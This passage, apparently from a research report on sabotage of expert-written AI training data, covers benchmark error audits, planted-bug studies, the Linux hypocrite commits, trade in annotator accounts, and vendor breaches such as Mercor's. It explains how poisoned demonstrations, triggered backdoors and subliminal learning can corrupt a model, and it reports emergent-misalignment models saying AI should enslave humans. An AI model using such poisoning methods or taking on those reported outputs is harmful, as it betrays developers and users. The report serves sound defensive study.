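| False fact | A memo gives the wrong filing deadline for one state | Doubt the deadline and look it up |
| Sound-looking but flawed reasoning | A proof applies a theorem where one of its conditions fails | Follow every step and know the conditions |
| Unsafe code or advice | A program works but lets strangers read private files | Try to break the program as well as use it |
| Selective omission | A treatment plan leaves out a dangerous drug interaction | Know what a complete plan would have mentioned |

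### Audits of questions written by experts

No public study appears to have planted errors in commercial expert data and counted how many the vendor's reviewers caught. *MedPhysBench* (2026) plants errors in a colleague's medical physics calculations, but it tests whether AI models notice them. The closest evidence about people comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions that experts write to test models.

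Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reviewer's expertise matters using *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. A vendor that asks a good chemist to check a biologist's answers may therefore get a review little better than a guess.

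*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. After later audits and corrections, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions or answers. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It would have been 25% if the review had flagged every question that a single expert disputed. One dissenting expert was not enough because question writers and other reviewers sometimes produced evidence the dissenter had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

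The organisers' selection method also favoured mistakes. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong official answer will nearly always pass that test. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. As an illustration, if just 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those stumped the models, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000. The same thing can happen in commercial work, where vendors pay annotators to write tasks that current models fail. A wrong answer helps the annotator meet that requirement, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

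In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck all 2,500 questions, with AI models as a second opinion. They accepted 668 without changes and revised 1,143. The other 689, or 28%, remained uncertain because the experts disagreed, lacked the necessary specialist knowledge or would have had to make unusual assumptions. That share is probably the best public estimate of how much expert work remains unverifiable after a serious check, though these questions are harder than most commercial tasks.

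Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only notation or the explanation, not the answer. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects each token. One revised question was how often the target would accept a token if both models were identical. The original solution gave a rate slightly below 100%, because a graphics chip can round the same calculation differently. The correct answer is exactly 100%, because the question was about the algorithm and the rounding comes from the hardware. A reviewer who knew something about graphics chips might have been more easily convinced by the wrong answer than one who knew nothing about them.

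Explanations were less reliable than answers. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept unchanged, 37% had an invalid answer and 66% had an invalid explanation. Invalid explanations hardly affect a benchmark, which usually scores only the final answer, but a model trained on them would learn bad reasoning even when the answer was correct.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched questions with auditors from the same subfield. In a condensed matter theory benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and discarded one. Many repairs supplied a missing assumption or convention. With the corrected questions and answers, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%, so flaws in the experts' work had caused much of the model's apparent failure.

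These errors were presumably honest, so they show what gets past reviewers when nobody is trying to deceive them. The percentages do not apply directly to vendors, which may check more or less strictly than benchmark organisers.

### Contractors who planted bugs

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors from its own training workforce to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were asked to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

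Other contractors then looked for the bugs. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Some bugs were hard to find, but McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

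The planted bugs were more serious on average than bugs ChatGPT had made by itself, and harder for people to spot. This comparison overstates the difference, because the ChatGPT bugs were ones a contractor had already noticed. Still, programmers with no special training in sabotage could write errors that their peers often missed.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The difference between these rates doesn't measure how much CriticGPT helped people find errors, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Some people may also have been persuaded by wrong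 criticism. CriticGPT invented more problems than human reviewers, although people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

An attacker could do as OpenAI's contractors did and use a critic to discard the errors it detects. A developer would make this harder by keeping its checking model private and not telling annotators which of their errors it found. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Its successor can search a whole project and run the code. Developers can tell it to report every suspected fault or only the most certain ones, but catching more real bugs also produces more false alarms.

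### The Linux patches

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested expert reviewers without telling them. They used false names to send proposed code changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The changes appeared to fix minor faults but were meant to introduce security weaknesses. Wu and Lu called them "hypocrite commits" and said they warned the reviewers before anyone could add the flawed code to Linux.

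The dispute began in April 2021, when another researcher from the university sent patches that the kernel's maintainers considered worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, barred the university from contributing. Wu and Lu had argued that they were studying a review process, not people, and the university's ethics board had decided that the work was not human research. The maintainers replied that they had spent time on bad patches for an experiment they had not agreed to join. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

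Wu and Lu presented the experiment as evidence that reviewers could miss hidden weaknesses, but the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board examined the five patches from the false accounts and concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid one. Five patches are too few to estimate how often a sabotaged patch would succeed.

The board's re-examination of 435 earlier contributions from the university is more informative. It found 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later changes had already repaired another 25. The board treated the faulty contributions as ordinary mistakes, and they had passed expert review in a project where anyone can read and test the code. A vendor's reviewers usually have less time and context.

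A vendor that tests its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue can avoid the same ethical mistake by telling reviewers when it hires them that it does this, and by keeping the errors out of the client's data.

### What wrong demonstrations teach beyond their subject

Code errors that reviewers cannot check can affect more than the code a model writes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness the answer did not mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile replies to unrelated questions. On a selected set of questions, for example, it said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice in about 20% of its answers, while the original model never did. In the version that Nature published in 2026, the rate reached 50% for a newer model.

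The code itself was only part of the cause, because training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. One plausible explanation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant on other tasks. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger, and the trained model seemed normal unless the trigger was present.

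*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. An expert who sabotages medical demonstrations could therefore also affect a model's answers on other subjects.

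The harm depends on how much of the data is wrong. An OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that broad misalignment appeared only once the incorrect share reached a threshold of 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that training on data that was 10% to 25% incorrect badly damaged GPT-4o's performance on the subject but not its general morals. If annotators contribute equally, reaching 25% would take ten people out of 40 corrupting everything they write, but only two in a specialist team of eight.

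Those two could still fail, because a developer would normally mix the team's work with far more data from elsewhere. The OpenAI team also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour. One malicious annotator is therefore less likely to cause the broad effect than to create a false belief about a narrow subject or a triggered backdoor. The broad effect may also expose the attacker, since a developer is more likely to notice a chatbot that praises tyrants than one that recommends the wrong dose of a rare drug. The OpenAI team could sometimes detect a change inside the model when only 5% of the data was wrong, before the model's answers became misaligned.

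Reviewing one item at a time can fail even when every item is true. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner's music. No single detail identified Hitler, but the trained model adopted his identity and gave misaligned answers on other subjects. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject any one item, though someone who read them all together might have recognised Hitler.

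Reading all the data together would not have revealed the problem in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point. This limits what an annotator could do with an ordinary chatbot, but it is another reason for developers to check where their data came from as well as what it contains.

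### Whether AI can check the experts

These limits on human reviewers may matter less if an AI model can check every item. In some fields, models now calculate better than human reviewers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. An automated analysis of the answers also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers adjusted the grading to allow for this.

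At that price, many previously unverifiable errors can be checked. In the example at the start of this section, a check was worth $50 per item, which rules out a $400 check but easily justifies a $3 one. Models can also find mistakes that many people have overlooked. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes using Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the problems and solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The model found a few errors, which people confirmed, and the researchers could not find any earlier public mention of them.

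When a model disagrees with an expert, someone still has to investigate which of them is right. Suppose experts supply 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the model never makes the same mistake as the expert. A model that is right 98% of the time will dispute the 100 wrong answers and 198 correct ones, so someone needs to investigate only 298 answers, about a third of which are wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54% in the same physics test. A model with that accuracy would dispute more than 4,600 answers, of which only about 2% would be wrong.

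Real audits show a similar contrast. Ansari and colleagues examined 22 undergraduate physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and traced 18 to faults in the question or its official answer. *Physics* (2025), another university-level benchmark, reports a check with two much smaller models. Its auditors reviewed 157 answers on which the two models agreed with each other but not with the official solution. They confirmed only six errors, because in most cases both models had made the same mistake.

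Strong models also share some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.7% on quantum field theory problems, but that the better models sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for. When reviewing, such a model might object to an expert's correct departure from the textbook and approve a textbook formula that a saboteur had misapplied.

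Good performance on these tests is also weaker evidence about commercial data than it seems, because vendors often want tasks that current models fail. On those tasks, comparing the expert's answer with a model's own is a poor check. The model may still recognise a bad step in a solution it could not have written, much as annotators can judge answers better than they can write them. A developer can make this more likely by giving the model tools, such as a program that runs the code or a database of court decisions.

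AI checking is hardest to justify for work without a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a concrete calculation only late in their work, after they have built a theory and decided which questions to ask of it. The researchers wrote their problems so that a computer could compare each numerical answer with the official one, which isn't possible for a legal strategy or a treatment plan. Uber's AI reviewer also raised far more false alarms on subjective rules than on formatting rules.

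A developer can still split a legal memo into smaller questions, as it would for human reviewers, and have a model check whether each cited case exists and supports the sentence that cites it. A saboteur could respond by keeping every sentence true but citing a slanted selection of precedents. The model would then have to judge which precedents mattered most.

To help catch omissions, a model could list what a complete answer should cover before it reads the expert's version. If the list includes a drug interaction that a doctor's treatment plan leaves out, the developer knows to check that omission. The doctor may have had good reason to think the interaction did not matter for this patient, or may have left it out to mislead the model being trained. The developer would have to pay another doctor to decide whether the plan was safe, and even then might not learn why the first doctor left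 the interaction out.

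## Rented, sold and stolen annotator accounts

A developer that cannot check a treatment plan has to trust that a doctor wrote it. The developer knows only that the plan came from an account that a vendor once matched to a doctor's name. Somebody else may be using the account by the time the work arrives.

| Arrangement | What happens | Whom it deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | The owner lets another person do the work for a share of the pay | The vendor and the developer |
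| Sale | The owner, or a broker, hands over the login for a fixed price | The vendor and the developer, and also the buyer if the account does not exist |
| Shared use | Relatives or friends take turns on one account | The vendor and the developer, who think one person is working |
| Identity theft | Someone opens or takes over an account in a stranger's name | The vendor, the developer and the stranger, who may never find out |
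| Impersonation at interview | A stand-in passes the interview and another person does the job | The interviewer, who assesses the wrong person's skills |

These arrangements can overlap. A thief might open an account in a stranger's name and rent it to an annotator who believes the stranger agreed. An owner who rents an account to a saboteur knows that someone else is doing the work, but probably doesn't know the saboteur's motive.

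### Undercover in the account trade

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as customers and account owners. They focused on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators, although people also advertised accounts with CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. A Facebook post led them to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, whose organiser advertised "verified" Outlier accounts in the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

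The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", who lived in Spain. A man calling himself Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, and said he got ten accounts a day this way. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for Bartolome's photo ID, so they did not learn whether the application would have succeeded.

Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Once paid, Rehan asked for another $30 for extra software, received it, and then demanded $50 more. The reporters, who had paid $100 and received nothing, refused.

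In a second experiment, they posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who owned an Outlier account and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One, Victor, called the offer "not bad" but said that the owner of a Canadian account paid 50%. Another sent images of work done on an Italian account. A third, Mugo, claimed to manage a team of annotators and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he didn't understand. Someone in India, where Outlier pays much less, offered Tudor an account for $25.

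The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson gave no direct answer, but said that everyone must pass identity verification before starting and that Outlier also uses fraud detection and "real-time behavioral signals". Because verification comes before the work, only the later monitoring is relevant to who does it.

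Most of these details come from people with something to sell, and Felix and Mugo both had reasons to exaggerate. The claim that accounts were blocked is more believable, because an annotator in Germany independently told the reporters that Outlier had begun banning significantly more people.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups were selling access to real and fake annotator accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider told it about them. The number of groups is not a measure of how many working accounts are sold or rented, since one seller can advertise in many groups and some sellers have no accounts to deliver. Scale's internal documents describe years of trouble with fraudulent and duplicate accounts.

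People traded accounts on other platforms before they traded annotator accounts. *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (Morris, 2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 80 Facebook groups with up to 800,000 members where people traded driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar services. One person offered to rent out an Uber Eats account for $65. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that renting is especially common among undocumented migrants, and that friends sometimes lend accounts for free.

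### Why annotators rent

Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an annotator can earn more for the same task by working through a foreign account. At Rehan's advertised $35 an hour and Tudor's 40% share, the annotator would receive $14 an hour and the account's owner $21. Anyone who would earn less than $14 an hour under their own name would gain from this. Some people have no legitimate way to do the work. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, employed many people in Kenya before it shut down there in March 2024.

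Most renters therefore want the account for ordinary reasons and have a reason to do good work with it. Victor blamed suspensions on people who submitted poor work. When an account is suspended, the renter loses a job and the owner loses a share of the pay, so both benefit from accurate answers. *Scams and Shadow Workers* does not report any renter who wanted to change what a model learned.

Nobody appears to have measured the quality of work from rented accounts. People who get around the rules do not all work carefully. Scale's Bulba project, for example, had spammers, some of whom came back after Scale caught them. Even an honest renter can be the wrong person for a task. If a developer wants to know which of two replies sounds more polite in Madrid, an annotator in Nairobi with a rented Spanish account may sincerely choose the wrong one. If the vendor bans the account, the ban applies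 to its owner, and the person who did the work can rent another.

### Could a hostile buyer acquire many identities?

An attacker with many accounts could outvote honest annotators or get around a cap on each person's contributions. The account trade seems to offer as many accounts as an attacker can afford, but they would be useful only if they were genuine, lasted long enough, had access to the right projects and appeared independent of one another.

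AlgorithmWatch's only attempt to buy an account failed, but one attempt is weak evidence of how often sellers deliver. Buyers of social media accounts can sometimes inspect the profile first. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale at a median price of $157, and its researchers could view the profiles of 11,457 of them. Annotator accounts have no public profiles, so sellers can more easily offer accounts that do not exist.

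Scams make working accounts more expensive, but still affordable. If every seller charges $100 and only one in five delivers, a buyer spends $500 on average to get a working account. Renting avoids this risk, because the owner earns nothing until the work is done. A saboteur who rented an account would also receive part of the pay.

*How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes Nigerian annotators who worked quietly for months despite Outlier's restrictions on their location. Then people on TikTok began publishing guides to doing the same, and thousands of new accounts appeared. Outlier responded with strict checks of government ID and froze thousands of accounts, including those of the experienced annotators. The episode suggests that such accounts can last for months until a vendor starts looking for them, and that the vendor can then freeze many at once.

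Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of blocking a given account on each working day. An attacker who writes five demonstrations a day needs 20 days to produce 100, the number of poisoned examples in Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack, and has a 67% chance of finishing before being blocked. An attacker who makes 50 comparisons a day needs 42 days to produce the 2,100 that Rando and Tramèr's backdoor required, and has a 43% chance. An attacker who is blocked sooner may still do some damage if the vendor keeps the work already submitted.

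The third condition is harder for a buyer to control. Victor's Canadian account had received no tasks that week, and the project on the Italian account had ended. Mugo said his accounts were for mathematics, physics, chemistry or generative AI, so a buyer might be able to choose a subject. Choosing a developer would be much harder, because vendors keep their clients' names secret.

If one in five accounts is genuine, two-thirds of the genuine ones last long enough and a quarter of those reach the right project, an attacker would need to buy 300 accounts to get ten useful ones. At $100 each, they would cost $30,000, which is little for a company or a government. These proportions are guesses, but they suggest that the price of accounts is a weak defence.

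Making the accounts look independent is probably the greater difficulty, since a vendor that connects two of them may then find the rest. A person who works 40 hours a week can also spend only an hour a week on each of 40 accounts, so extra accounts would give that person more votes on the same items but no more time to produce data. To produce more, the attacker would need other people, such as the team Mugo claimed to have, and one of them might report the scheme. A dishonest team leader might present the attacker's instructions as the client's, but annotators who log in to the vendor's platform can usually read the real ones.

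### State-backed identity fraud

North Korea has overcome some of these difficulties on a large scale. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of state-controlled workers who get remote jobs with Western companies under false identities. They pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, verify identities and provide fingerprints. Dozens of teams hire such helpers, and some teams pass entire jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. These freelancers may not know that North Korea is involved.

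Criminal cases support this account. In October 2026, US authorities charged 14 people and raided dozens of "laptop farms" in Texas, where accomplices keep employers' computers online so that workers abroad can control them. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operation took $3 million from 70 employers, an average of about $43,000 each. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, about twice its total a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

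The security firm Nisos found that in one common arrangement, a local person acts as the employee while an operative does the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. Victor described the same split with the owner of the Canadian account. The fraud has also spread from programming to healthcare and sales, according to *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026). Training-data vendors also recruit from these professions.

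No public evidence confirms that any of these workers has annotated data for an AI model. The closest evidence is a Forbes report that employees of Mercor suspected North Korean operatives had worked for the company, using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks. Several sources described the suspicion, but it is unconfirmed, and the report doesn't make clear whether the suspected operatives worked as annotators. North Koreans also found freelance jobs on Upwork throughout 2021 and 2022, allegedly through accounts they hired Russians to create, according to a United Nations report described in NK News' *North Korean IT workers sell their skills on freelance platform Upwork*. OpenAI recruited some of InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork in the same period, but no evidence connects those annotators to the North Korean workers.

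North Korea's main aim is money. The FBI estimates that the government takes 85–90% of what the workers earn, so it would lose income if they were dismissed for corrupting their work. The fraud is strong evidence that a state can place many people in remote jobs under false names, but it gives little reason to think that any state wants to sabotage training data. A government that wanted to do so could start with the workers it had already placed.

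A North Korean annotator could do harm without giving any false answers. Most of the workers have to record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working, so they almost always take data from their employers, according to the FBI. On an annotation project, the recordings would capture the instructions, rubrics and test questions, which would help a later attacker.

### What an identity check proves

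A document check at sign-up is evidence that the applicant had access to a real person's ID, but not of who will use the account afterwards. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, describes people who supply images of their own documents so that North Koreans can open accounts. In such cases the document is genuine and the name matches the face. LinkedIn has the same weakness. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that pay people for the use of their ID-verified profiles and then send messages in their names.

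Document checks still make fraud harder. A vendor can refuse to accept the same document twice, so anyone who wants 40 accounts needs documents from 40 people. The checks also give the vendor a name to investigate if something goes wrong, although for a rented account it will be the owner's name, not the renter's.

A live video interview is better evidence, because the vendor can see whether the person matches the ID and can answer questions about their supposed profession. But it shows only who attended the interview, and someone else may do the work. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Recruits Foreign Proxies To Evade US Hiring Checks* (2026) reports that people from third countries now stand in for North Koreans at interviews. The researcher Hayden McKenzie gained access to a North Korean cell's Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit called Jasmine. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker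 Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the cell chose Jasmine for spoken English. Jasmine had no technical skills, but within days was speaking to a client's chief executive while other members did the technical work.

The face on a video call may be a recording. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who played recordings of real people to make victims think they were meeting with someone they knew. The hackers controlled the fake meeting software, so the trick would be harder to use in a call that a vendor hosts. A recording also cannot answer an unexpected question. A vendor could also ask annotators, at unpredictable times, to explain something they had recently submitted. An owner who had rented out their account would struggle to explain the work unless the renter had briefed them.

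Among these checks, only behavioural signals bear directly on who is working now. The governments' joint alert lists several, including payment to an account in a different name, frequent changes of contact details, implausibly long hours, and logins to one account from several internet addresses within a short time. All of them can have innocent explanations. For example, an annotator may change their name after marrying, or log in from home and then from a train. The FBI warns that no single indicator is reliable and that aggressive screening is unusually likely to harm legitimate workers.

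Suppose that 2% of a vendor's 30,000 accounts have been rented, sold or stolen, and that a signal flags 80% of these compromised accounts but also 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 480 compromised accounts and 1,470 honest ones, so only about a quarter of its flags will be correct. If the vendor investigates only accounts flagged by two such signals, and the signals are independent, about 84% of the accounts it investigates will be compromised, but it will miss 216 of the 600 compromised accounts. Real signals are rarely independent, since an honest annotator who moves abroad may trigger several at once.

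For this reason, the FBI recommends combining many weak signals and rechecking a person's identity throughout their employment. According to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), Outlier already combines identity checks with screen monitoring, which the privacy group noyb has challenged in five complaints and Scale defends.

Even a perfect identity check would not show what an annotator intends. A saboteur working alone under their own name would pass, and Victor would fail however good the work was. Identity checks also depend on the vendor reporting the results honestly. McKenzie concluded with high confidence that a US staffing agency was a front for Jasmine's cell, and that its American chief executive placed operatives with clients under false identities and covered for them when a placement went wrong.

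## Compromised vendors and subcontractors

McKenzie believes that one staffing agency placed operatives under false names. Such an agency could also change the work that those operatives and everyone else hand in. Security engineers distinguish breaches of *confidentiality*, in which someone copies data they have no right to see, from breaches of *integrity*, in which someone changes data that other people rely on. Copying a file of preference comparisons reveals what the developer wants its model to do, but the developer still trains the same model. Reversing 90 labels out of 30,000, as Wu and colleagues did, can change which answer the reward model scores higher.

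Someone who steals data from a vendor may also be able to tamper with a client's systems if the data includes passwords or access keys. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. One client, the coding-tool company Cursor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which Cursor says led to a tampered software extension in its marketplace. Fireworks does not sell annotations, but an annotation vendor that holds a client's keys creates the same risk.

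### What someone inside a vendor can change

A malicious annotator can corrupt only the tasks they receive, and a reviewer may then check their work. Neither limit applies to someone who can edit the delivery file, such as a vendor's employee or an intruder with an employee's login. Having several annotators label each item does not prevent this, because the attacker can change the majority's label after the vote. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor took about 2,100 corrupted comparisons. If an attacker spread that many across the work of 1,000 honest annotators, each would have about two altered labels under their name, too few for any reliability estimate to detect. The annotators might not notice even if they saw the altered labels, since most participants in Wu's experiment did not point out swapped choices.

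An attacker could rewrite the instructions instead, but this is easier to discover than editing a delivery file, because hundreds of people may read the instructions and some may ask why they changed.

Control over task assignments is useful to an attacker with accomplices. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 annotators, two of whom are colluding, and assigns three people to each comparison at random. The two will share only about one comparison in 166,500, so in a dataset of 50,000 they will probably never form a majority. An employee who controls the assignments could put them together on every comparison about a chosen subject.

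Anyone who can edit the record of which annotator produced each label can mislead an investigation into false labels. If the developer traces a false label to the wrong account, it may delete an honest annotator's work and keep the saboteur's.

### From the developer to the annotator

A developer's order can pass through several organisations before anyone starts work. The vendor Scale AI, for example, runs its own platform, Outlier. Some vendors also hire local companies to recruit and supervise annotators, and some teams form without permission, like the one Mugo claimed to manage. The table shows what each party can usually see.

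| Link | What it sees of the next link | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor's delivery file and quality reports | Rejected work, and the people behind the account numbers |
| Vendor | Accounts, submissions and review decisions on the platform | Changes that a contractor makes before submission |
| Platform | Logins, working hours and payment details | Whether one contractor controls several accounts |
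| Local contractor | The annotators it hires and their drafts | Whether an annotator passes the work to someone else |

Suppose the developer receives a legal memo with a false filing deadline. The vendor can look up the account that submitted it, but the account may belong to a local contractor with 20 annotators. The contractor may say that one of them wrote the deadline, and the annotator may say that a supervisor changed it. Unless somebody kept the first draft, the developer cannot tell which of them is lying.

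Most annotators, in turn, know the developer only as "the client", so they have no way to check whether an instruction came from the developer, the vendor or a contractor who altered it on the way.

### The Mercor breach

The attack that reached Mercor in March 2026 began when a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that searches software for security flaws. Mercor used LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets programs connect to AI models from many companies, and LiteLLM used Trivy. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's release system ran the tampered scanner in an environment that also held long-lived publishing passwords. The attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and searched each computer that installed them for more passwords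 and keys.

Mercor told affected annotators in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but those dates allow for almost a week of access. A spokesperson told Nolan that Mercor was "one of thousands of companies" affected (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Other vendors may therefore have been affected without announcing it.

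Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. Nolan reports that it published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. These figures come from the hackers and court filings, and Mercor has not confirmed them. Copies of identity documents could help someone open annotator accounts in other people's names.

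The breach also worried AI companies because Mercor worked for several of them at once, and the stolen files might have shown how each chose its data and instructed its annotators. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

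In a public update that June, Mercor (2026) reported that the breach had exposed sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. This is compatible with a lawsuit's figure of more than 40,000 people affected, which would be less than 1% of five million. Mercor also said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory. Mercor continued to grow despite the loss, and by July it was negotiating to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

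No public account describes the intruder altering training data. Mercor's update and notice describe only copying, and an extortion group has more to gain from copying data than from quietly editing it. But Mercor has not said whether its investigators compared its datasets with earlier copies, so alteration can't be ruled out. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* notes that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among its project tools. Someone with a stolen login to a tool like these could edit instructions or task lists as well as read them.

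Mercor said that many of its customers have annotators work on the customer's own platform, which is one reason to expect little damage of either kind. An intruder at Mercor could not edit those customers' finished labels without also breaking into the customers' systems, but might still be able to change who gets hired.

### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, anyone with the link could open Scale AI project files stored in Google Docs. Business Insider examined thousands of pages across 85 of these files, according to TechRepublic. They included at least seven confidential manuals for Google describing weaknesses in its chatbot Bard, with instructions for contractors on addressing them. Some of the manuals still carried Google's branding. The Meta files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak. Other files described at least ten xAI projects, one of which had 700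 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of subjects.

Reading these files was a breach of confidentiality. Some were also editable, so a stranger might have been able to compromise their integrity by rewriting a manual or a list of prompts.

Other files were spreadsheets that listed thousands of contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Contractors told Business Insider that people with the link could edit some of the documents. If a list of suspected cheats was among these, a saboteur could have removed their own name from it or added an honest reviewer's. One file named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", which shows that a wrong entry could lead to someone losing their job.

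Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not reply. TechRepublic reports no evidence that anyone changed the instructions, prompts or labels. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, so Scale could have looked for unexplained changes, but it does not appear to have announced the result of any such check.

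Scale AI's loss of clients around that time is poor evidence of how seriously those clients took the exposure of the documents. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, which gave Meta's competitors a separate reason to leave. OpenAI was already winding down its use of Scale and confirmed its exit before the documents became news, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

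### A feedback platform that corrupts one subject

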